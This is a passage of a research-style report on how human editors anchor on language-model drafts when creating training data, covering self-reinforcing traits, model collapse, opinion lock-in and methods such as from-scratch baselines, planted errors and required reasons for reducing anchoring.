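The previous section's example, a trait in 90% of drafts that editors want in 30% but reconsider only a quarter of the time, can be extended to several rounds. If the developer trains on the edits by SFT and the model learns the rate exactly, then each round follows this rule:

new rate = 0.75 × old rate + 0.25 × 30%

The rate falls from 90% to 75%, then 64%, 55% and 49%. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 30%, and after ten rounds the rate is about 33%. Anchoring slows the correction, but the trait never becomes more common. Enough rounds will bring the trait close to the rate the editors want, provided that their preference doesn't change and they sometimes notice the trait.

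Now suppose that each round of training also doubles the odds of the trait. If 75% of the edited responses have the trait, its odds are 3 to 1. Training doubles them to 6 to 1, so the new model uses the trait about 86% of the time.

| | Anchoring only, starting at 90% | Odds also double, starting at 90% | Odds also double, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 75% | 86% | 46% |
| After round 2 | 64% | 84% | 59% |
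| After round 3 | 55% | 82% | 68% |
| After round 4 | 49% | 82% | 74% |
| In the long run | 30% | 81% | 81% |

Only the last column shows self-reinforcement, because the trait starts at exactly the rate the editors want and still climbs to 81%.

If the editors rewrote every draft to suit themselves, the trait would settle at 46%, because their edits would return it to 30% each round before training doubled the odds again. When they reconsider just a quarter of drafts, most of each round's increase remains in the edits, and training doubles the odds from that higher level. Even if training raises the odds by only a fifth each round, the trait settles at 48% with anchored editors, compared with 34% with editors who rewrite every draft.

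These figures are illustrative, since the doubling is an assumption and no real training process is so regular. But they show that a developer worried about self-reinforcement should look for whatever raises a trait's odds between one round of edits and the next round of drafts.

### What could do the amplifying

The way a model picks its words may make its style reinforce itself. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model favour its likelier choices. When a trait depends on one choice between two words, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. A word that the model would otherwise use in 90% of drafts then appears in almost 99%, while one at 30% drops to about 16%. Lowering the temperature therefore exaggerates the model's habits, whatever editors think of them. Fanton and colleagues used a related method, which leaves out the least likely words at each step,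 and it may explain part of the growing repetition.

Selecting drafts before or after editing could have a similar effect. The strictest filter that Tekiroğlu and colleagues tried let through many generic replies, and reviewers in Fanton and colleagues' loop could approve a stock reply without editing it. If a model's most typical responses are also the easiest to approve, they will make up a larger share of the training data than of the model's original output.

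Preference training can also amplify biases. Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators with a moderate bias, and DPO produced a model that showed the bias almost every time. With a low beta, DPO can also change a model more than the editors asked for. This would make the model less likely to use phrases that editors often delete, but more likely to use phrases that they often add, including any they picked up from reading drafts.

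Editors who revise drafts with a chatbot may also push the text away from human writing. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays, the results ended up in a part of the embedding space, a map of meanings, where no human essay had been. If many editors worked this way, each round could move the text further from anything people write.

### Models trained on their own output

A trait can also disappear or take over by chance. In a 2024 study by Shumailov and others, language models trained on their own output concentrated more and more on a few likely words, and eventually produced text unlike the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweight it to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. A fair die has about a 73% chance of losing at least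 one number this way in the first round.

Training on edits differs because editors can add back a trait that happens to be missing from a round's drafts, but they often overlook omissions, as the oncologists' replies suggest. Smaller datasets are also more likely to miss rare kinds of reply. A kind that makes up 1% of what a model writes would be missing from 100 drafts about 37% of the time, but from 500 drafts less than 1% of the time.

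The most severe experiments involve no people. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a test on medical text with GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, in which each of four successive generations trained only on records that the previous one had written. Pathological variability still declined even though every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which is close to how a developer fine-tunes a new model.

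Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that such experiments are unrealistic because each generation's output replaces all the earlier data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each one write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out text rose with each generation, and one model soon produced nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on a larger collection made up only of model output still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered as well as the total amount. The error also rose faster when the models wrote at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which fits the idea that sampling amplifies.

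This result is only partly reassuring for anyone who trains on edits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first dataset helps, but it doesn't test the value of keeping human writing. A low error also doesn't guarantee variety. In the same test on pictures of faces, adding the new images to the old ones greatly slowed the rise in error, but the generated faces still lost small details such as glasses while keeping broad differences such as gender.

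Fanton and colleagues kept their original data. The experts' 880 pairs made up 35% of GPT-2's training data before the fourth round, but the replies still became more repetitive. In the arithmetic above, from-scratch text helps only if its share of the data doesn't shrink. If half of every round's training data is from-scratch text with the trait at 30%, the trait settles at 57% instead of 81%. If the developer collects from-scratch text once and keeps adding edits, the rate drifts back towards 81%.

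Researchers still disagree about how severe collapse is. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, but also reports criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training conditions. Neither side addresses text that a person has partly rewritten.

### When the editors change too

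The example so far assumes that the editors always want the trait in 30% of responses. But people who edit a model's drafts for months may come to want what the model writes. Suppose that training doesn't amplify the trait, but that after each round the editors' preferred rate moves a tenth of the way towards the rate in the drafts they have just read. The trait still becomes less common in the drafts, but the editors' preferred rate rises until the two rates meet at 47%. Further rounds change nothing, because the editors are now satisfied. A developer would see the edits getting smaller and conclude that the model had learned what people want, although the editors' preferences had also moved towards the model's drafts.

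Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a loop of this kind between a chatbot and its users. In their mathematical model, the users and the chatbot all try to estimate some unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the chatbot, which forms its own estimate by listening to the users. Neither side realises that it is partly hearing its own opinion back. The loop leads everyone to a false answer when

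number of users × weight the chatbot gives each user × weight each user gives the chatbot > 1

Suppose the chatbot becomes one unit more confident. Each user adopts a fraction of that confidence, and the chatbot then takes back a fraction of each user's. The total that returns is the number of users times the two fractions. If it is above 1, confidence grows with every round while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the early errors outweigh them. If it is below 1, the added confidence fades and everyone finds the right answer. With 100 users, the total exceeds 1 when both fractions are above 0.1.

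Developers who treat edited responses as independent evidence of what people want make the same mistake as the chatbot in this model. The more editors there are, the more times their shared draft is counted. But editors, unlike the people in the model, aren't estimating a number, and their task often has no single right answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it represents a larger group, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge, which their model leaves out, would work against lock-in.

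They also simulated 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1 Nano, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the same model summarized the group's opinions and presented the summary as expert advice. After 200 rounds, the agents' opinions had clustered near one end of the scale on all four topics. People might not behave like this. All the agents were copies of one model, so its leanings may have determined where they ended up.

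The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend turned downwards at each of the three points where a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

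### Editors who push back

People can also move away from a model's style once they recognise it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers after researchers pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it. "Significant", which is also typical of ChatGPT but had drawn less attention, kept spreading. The thesis also cites evidence that words typical of ChatGPT have become 25% to 50% more common in speech each year since its release. Text that people write from scratch today may therefore contain some of a model's style.

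Mezeklieva tested what happens when successive editors try to escape a model's style. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words, and each passed through a chain of five editors, all native English speakers. The instructions asked each editor to make the text read more convincingly as human writing and described a professor who would judge it. Editors also saw two sample articles that supposedly showed how the model currently wrote. From the second editor on, GPT-5.2 had produced these samples by imitating the previous editor's revisions, so the style to avoid kept changing.

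Editors didn't run out of ideas in any of the chains. Only 5 of the 105 editors thought they hadn't improved the text, and three of those had changed nothing. Four of the five were among the last two editors in their chains, so the task may have been getting harder.

But the texts became steadily plainer. Vocabulary variety, measured by a type-token ratio adjusted for text length, fell by about 10 points per editor, from starting scores of roughly 115 to 290. The combined vocabulary of all the texts at the same stage also narrowed, so editors were simplifying in similar ways. Sentence structure didn't change measurably. Errors rose to about 0.7 per 100 words over the first two editors and then levelled off, but the rise wasn't statistically reliable. Editors often said they had chosen simpler words, shortened sentences or cut examples. Mezeklieva suggests that simplifying is the easiest way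 to sound human when people have little time and can't agree on a strategy.

The experiment had no group that edited the articles without trying to sound human, so repeated editing of any kind might have made the vocabulary less varied. It also didn't retrain the model, and GPT-5.2 only received the previous editor's changes in its prompt. There were no human-written articles for comparison, so the lower scores may partly reflect a return to ordinary newspaper vocabulary. Still, a developer who tells editors to remove a model's style shouldn't assume the result will be more varied. If most editors make the same easy changes, a model trained on their work could learn a plainer style that is just as uniform.

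## How can anchoring be measured and reduced while edits are being collected?

A developer can't tell from light edits alone whether the editors approved of the drafts or barely read them. In LAMP, writers made about a quarter as many edits to drafts they rated 10 out of 10 as to drafts they rated 2. But an HTER of 0.05 might come from a careful editor working on an excellent draft or a careless editor working on a bad one.

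Other figures from the logs have the same weakness. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, measured how much of a text came from a chatbot. They broke each text into overlapping runs of words and counted a run as the chatbot's if it appeared in a chatbot response but not in the request that led to it:

adoption = runs that came from the chatbot / all runs in the text

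They used runs of ten words for short stories and three words for product pitches of 100 to 125 words. Unlike HTER, this measure works when people take pieces from several drafts. But it also counts wording they would have chosen anyway, especially in the pitches, since everyone got the same list of camera features to mention. Time spent is no better as a guide, since Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long workers took and how accurate they were.

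To measure anchoring, a developer has to plan a comparison before collecting the edits.

### Comparing edits with from-scratch text

The most direct way to measure anchoring is to have the same pool of people answer a random share of the prompts without a draft. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 of 10,000 prompts for this. If a trait appears in 30% of the from-scratch responses and 75% of the edited ones, anchoring raised the trait's frequency by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

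The developer should discard unsuitable prompts before dividing the rest between editing and writing from scratch. Wang and colleagues left out drafts that needed a complete rewrite, and doing that after the division would remove hard prompts from the edited group only. Each editor should also do some of both tasks, because people differ in style. Editors who have worked on drafts for months may write like the model even without a draft, so it would help to have some new recruits write from scratch too.

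This design works poorly for rare traits. If an error appears in 1% of responses, 1,000 from-scratch responses will contain only about ten cases.

### Giving editors different drafts

A developer can also measure a draft's influence without collecting responses written from scratch. The model writes two different drafts for each prompt, and the developer randomly assigns one to each editor. If the drafts had no influence, the two sets of edited responses would be alike on average.

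Psychologists measure anchoring on numbers in the same way. *What have I just done?* gives the example of people who estimate the length of the Mississippi after considering whether it is longer than either 2,000 miles or 70 miles. The anchoring index, which Shortform's *The Anchoring Effect* describes for guesses like these, divides the difference between the average guesses by the difference between the anchors. For edits, it becomes:

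anchoring index = difference between the edited versions / difference between the drafts

Suppose 80% of one kind of draft and 20% of the other contain firm conclusions, and after editing the figures are 65% and 35%. The index is (65 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, so half of the difference between the drafts remained after editing. An index of 0 would mean that the choice of draft had no effect on the edited versions, and an index of 1 would mean that the whole difference remained. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index was 20 / 55, or 0.36.

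If the editors moved both kinds of draft halfway to the same preferred rate of firm conclusions, that rate must be 50%, because 65 is halfway between 80 and 50, and 35 is halfway between 20 and 50. Researchers can check this by having the same people write from scratch. If those people reach firm conclusions only 30% of the time without a draft, reading a draft of either kind may have changed what they want.

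The index is reliable only if the drafts differ enough. In Toral's translation data, neural drafts from English into French had 3.6 points less vocabulary variety than statistical ones, and the gap after editing was 1.2 points, which gives an index of 0.33. For Spanish into German, the gap was only 1.4 points before editing and 2.1 after, which gives an index of 1.5. This high value is probably due more to the small gap between the drafts than to the editors.

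In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate group to make estimates without an anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. A developer could do the same with the length of replies people write from scratch, asking the model for some drafts at the 15th percentile and others at the 85th. The drafts would then differ clearly in length but stay within the range that people write.

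The index can't measure anchoring on a trait that both drafts share. If the word "guiding" is equally common in both, the index is undefined because it divides by the difference between them, which is zero. Only text written from scratch can show that people hardly use the word when they write alone.

### Planting errors

For factual mistakes, a developer can put known errors into some drafts and count how many remain after editing, as Biro and colleagues did with their physicians. Beck and colleagues use two rates:

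undercorrection = wrong items the person accepted / all wrong items

overcorrection = correct items the person rejected / all correct items

Both rates are needed, because a person who rejects everything has an undercorrection rate of zero. When people edit text, the second rate should count only changes that make a correct claim wrong, since rewording a correct sentence does no harm.

Planted errors show anchoring most clearly when they are mistakes nobody would make alone, such as a particular typo in a drug's name. For more common mistakes, the developer needs to know how often people make them without a draft. The developer can also plant omissions, for example by deleting the sentence that tells a patient to come in, and count how many editors put it back.

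Planted errors also need checking to confirm that they are flawed as intended. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write eight suggestions for improving each student's research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. They read 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended. Before training on the edits, the developer must also remove any planted errors that editors missed. Editors who suspect a trap may read more closely than usual, which would make the measured rate of missed errors too low.

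### Separating the draft's influence from the editor's

Suppose two editors each revise a long and a short draft of the same reply. The table gives invented word counts for the edited versions.

| | Long draft | Short draft |
|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 190 | 130 |
| Editor B | 170 | 110 |

The average is 150 words. Versions of the long draft average 30 words more than that, and versions of the short draft 30 fewer. Editor A averages 10 more, and editor B 10 fewer. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here it splits exactly into two parts:

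total variance = 30² (from the draft) + 10² (from the editor) = 1,000

The draft accounts for 90% of the variation in length and the editor for 10%. This 0.9 is the r in the formula for effective sample size, so if five editors shared a draft, their choices about length would count as only about 1.1 independent opinions.

Human editors shouldn't revise two drafts for the same prompt, because they would remember the first. Each editor can work on one draft per prompt across many prompts, with at least two drafts for each prompt and two editors for each draft. A mixed-effects model, a type of regression, can then estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts, from drafts and from editors. With only one draft per prompt, it couldn't separate the draft's influence from the prompt's.

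Tao and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to students' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Students varied a lot, and one who was a standard deviation more accepting than average had about 3.6 times the average student's odds of accepting the same suggestion. Acceptance hardly varied among the eight types of suggestion once the model accounted for whether a suggestion was flawed, which had a large effect.

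### Asking for a plan before showing the draft

Before seeing a draft, editors could write a short answer or a list of what the response must cover. An oncologist who had written down that the patient should come in would be more likely to notice if the draft didn't say so. The notes would also record what the editor wanted beforehand, which would help show whether the draft changed it.

Planning seems to protect ideas better than style. In Dong and Yakura's study, when people thought of their own metaphors, the metaphors stayed varied but the explanations did not. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study noted details for their letters before the model wrote a draft, but their edited texts still had much of the model's style.

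Jo and Raghavan gave 200 people up to five minutes to plan a short story before half of them got access to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The finished stories written with the model varied in wording about as much as those written alone, but they were more alike on most measures of meaning and style. In a second experiment, 400 people wrote product pitches without a planning stage, and the pitches written with the model were more alike in wording too. Planning might explain the difference, but the pitches were also much shorter and had to mention the same features. Neither experiment compared people with and without a planning stage, so neither tests the effect of planning itself.

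Planning adds time to every response, and editors may stick to a hasty first answer even when the draft has a better one. None of these studies trained a model on the results.

### Changing how the draft appears

Editors who see several drafts can compare them and may notice that the model's choices weren't the only options. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two that had different roles. On argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity between the ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 for those who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

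Two assistants seemed to preserve the variety of ideas, but the difference between one and two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065). People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and found the help less useful. The assistants commented on people's own writing instead of supplying drafts. Kumar and colleagues also changed both the number of assistants and their roles, so two similar drafts might not have the same effect.

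Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing annotators alternative labels or the model's confidence, but didn't test either. Their experiment shows that presentation matters. All five people chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the labels were already highlighted, and as few as 28% when they appeared only as text. A developer could show the draft beside an empty answer box instead of inside it, so that editors have to choose what to copy.

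In the title of *AnchoredAI (2025)*, "anchored" refers to comments attached to passages. The paper compared such comments with a chat window. People who got comments pasted fewer words, made more selective changes and changed a smaller share of the document, and the quality of their revisions was similar. Small changes are reassuring when people revise their own writing, but not when they edit a model's draft, so a developer can't simply treat them as a sign of success there.

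### Making editors look more closely

Baumler and colleagues suggest pointing out to editors the traces of a model's style that remain after editing, but they haven't tested this. It would address editors' failure to notice words like "guiding". It takes little effort, though the list of traces needs updating with each new model. They also warn that telling people which words to remove could override their own idea of how they sound. That matters less for training data, where developers care about how often a word appears across the whole dataset.

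A better-tested way to reduce anchoring is to make people give reasons. Tao and colleagues ran their trial in a university data science course. In the main comparison, 129 students chose which of the eight suggestions to accept, and half of them also had to write a short reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
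| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 s | 123 s |
| Median time, other students | 121 s | 297 s |

Giving reasons led students to reject more flawed suggestions without rejecting more good ones. But it more than doubled the time they took, and they still accepted two-fifths of the flawed suggestions. Many reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding", and some students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for every flawed suggestion.

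Workers in Beck and colleagues' study let more errors through when only rejecting a figure required extra work. Tao and colleagues asked for a reason either way, so accepting was no longer the easy choice. Editing usually has the same imbalance as Beck and colleagues' study, since changing a sentence takes work and keeping it takes none. Wang and colleagues' editors summarised what they had changed, but a developer who wants to reduce anchoring could also ask why they kept each main claim. Nobody in Tao and colleagues' study edited a finished draft, so it isn't clear that asking for reasons would work as well for editing.

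Other prompts to think have had weaker effects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)*, participants rated twice, before and after an exercise, how ready an AI's plan and draft were. The "Assumptions" exercise led more people to change their rating than no exercise did, but the effect was small. Neither the "WhatIf" exercise nor the two combined made a significant difference. The study counted changes in either direction, so a changed rating wasn't necessarily a better one.

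### Separating critics from editors

Wang and colleagues had some people criticise a draft and others edit it. Critics have less reason to overlook a problem when someone else has to fix it. The critics also saw two models' responses to the same prompt before finalising their feedback, so they could compare them.

Edits that followed the feedback lengthened responses by about 33 characters on average, while edits based on the editor's own opinion shortened them by about 122. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. Separating critiquing from editing should therefore help editors add missing content, if the critics notice that it's missing.

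Each edited response needs several critics as well as an editor, which adds to the cost. The critics also read the draft before commenting, so they may accept its interpretation of the prompt. Having them list what a good response needs before they read the draft would address this. The method can also reduce variety, because editors must follow the feedback and leave out their own ideas. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the method with having one person both critique and edit, or with writing from scratch.

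### Paying for thoroughness

Bonuses for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' study. Hazra and colleagues paid researchers $15 plus a bonus of up to $16.50 to encourage careful editing of abstracts, but their study wasn't designed to test the bonus's effect.

Jo and Raghavan found a larger effect when they rewarded originality. They told half of the participants to aim to stand out and offered bonuses for the most original submissions. They offered the others a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality. Among people who used the model to write product pitches, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts on six of seven measures of meaning and style. Their median adoption score was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for those rewarded for quality. The same pattern appeared in the stories but wasn't statistically significant.

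Simmons and colleagues found that money helps when people know which way to adjust, which may explain the difference. Workers offered a bonus for accuracy still don't know which figures are wrong, but writers offered a bonus for originality know to move away from what the model would produce for everyone. The instructions changed along with the bonus, so the money may not have mattered much.

The originality bonus modestly reduced technical quality, and the texts were still less varied than texts people wrote alone. Originality is also the wrong goal for many training responses, such as instructions for taking a medicine. Paying by the number of changes instead may encourage editors to reword text needlessly or to edit with a chatbot.

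### Mixing in from-scratch text

Text written from scratch restores variety that editors would not add to a draft. Fanton and colleagues reduced repetition partly by adding outside material. No trial in this area has varied the share of text written from scratch and measured what models trained on the data learned.

In the earlier example where training doubles a trait's odds each round, the trait's frequency settles at about 76% instead of 81% if a tenth of each round's data is written from scratch. A tenth may therefore be enough to measure anchoring but far too little to correct it.

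If editors worked at the speeds of Tekiroğlu and colleagues' experts, writing a tenth of the replies from scratch would raise the average time per reply from 76 seconds to 116, and writing half would raise it to 278. Concentrating the from-scratch work on prompts where editors seem most anchored would take less time. Berzak and colleagues similarly suggest annotating from scratch where parsers disagree, though this wouldn't catch mistakes that the parsers share.

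### When to edit and when to write from scratch

Drafts don't always save much time. The table compares the time people took with a model's help and without it.

| Task | Study | Time with help |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to hateful posts | Tekiroğlu and colleagues | 84% less |
| Translation with Google's drafts | Sarti and colleagues | 24% to 54% less, depending on language |
| CT reports, compared with a template | Acosta and colleagues | 24% less |
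| Short stories, with a chatbot | Jo and Raghavan | 10% less |
| Labelling quotes, with GPT-4's suggestions | Schroeder and colleagues | 17% to 45% more |

Participants spent some of the extra time in the last row answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. The story writers had a minimum writing time and a bonus to earn, which may have kept them from finishing sooner. Baumler and colleagues' participants found writing on their own only somewhat more demanding and time-consuming than editing.

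Help from a model often improves quality. Essays in Kumar and colleagues' experiment scored 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale with one assistant and 0.23 higher with two. GPT-5.2 gave the scores, which agreed fairly well with human ratings. But higher average scores don't make the collection more varied, and a developer has to decide whether quality or variety matters more.

Although a draft supplies an answer, an editor who couldn't have written that answer may not be able to check it. Tao's students usually identified the flaw when they rejected an illogical interpretation of results, but when they rejected an irrelevant data source or an unsuitable structure, they often said only that the change was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues required people who judged science and coding responses to have relevant qualifications, such as a degree or software engineering experience. If no available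 editor could write a response from scratch, the developer also has no such response to measure anchoring against.

Anchoring matters little when there is a correct result and someone checks it. If a response has to be a table with certain columns, it does no harm for every editor to keep the draft's columns. The same is true of code that passes good tests, or of a date the editor looks up. Drafts are a sensible starting point for such work, and planted errors can show whether editors check them. When the model's draft is so bad that an editor would need to replace all of it, writing from scratch is simpler.

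Anchoring matters much more for opinions, personal voice and creative work, where many different responses would be good and the developer wants to know which ones people would choose. For these tasks, it makes the most sense to have people write from scratch, or at least decide what to say before they see a draft.

Many prompts call for both judgement and facts that can be checked. When someone asks whether to take a job abroad, an editor could write the recommendation without seeing a model's draft, then correct a model's explanation of the tax and visa rules. This would keep the editor's judgement independent and save time on the parts that can be checked.
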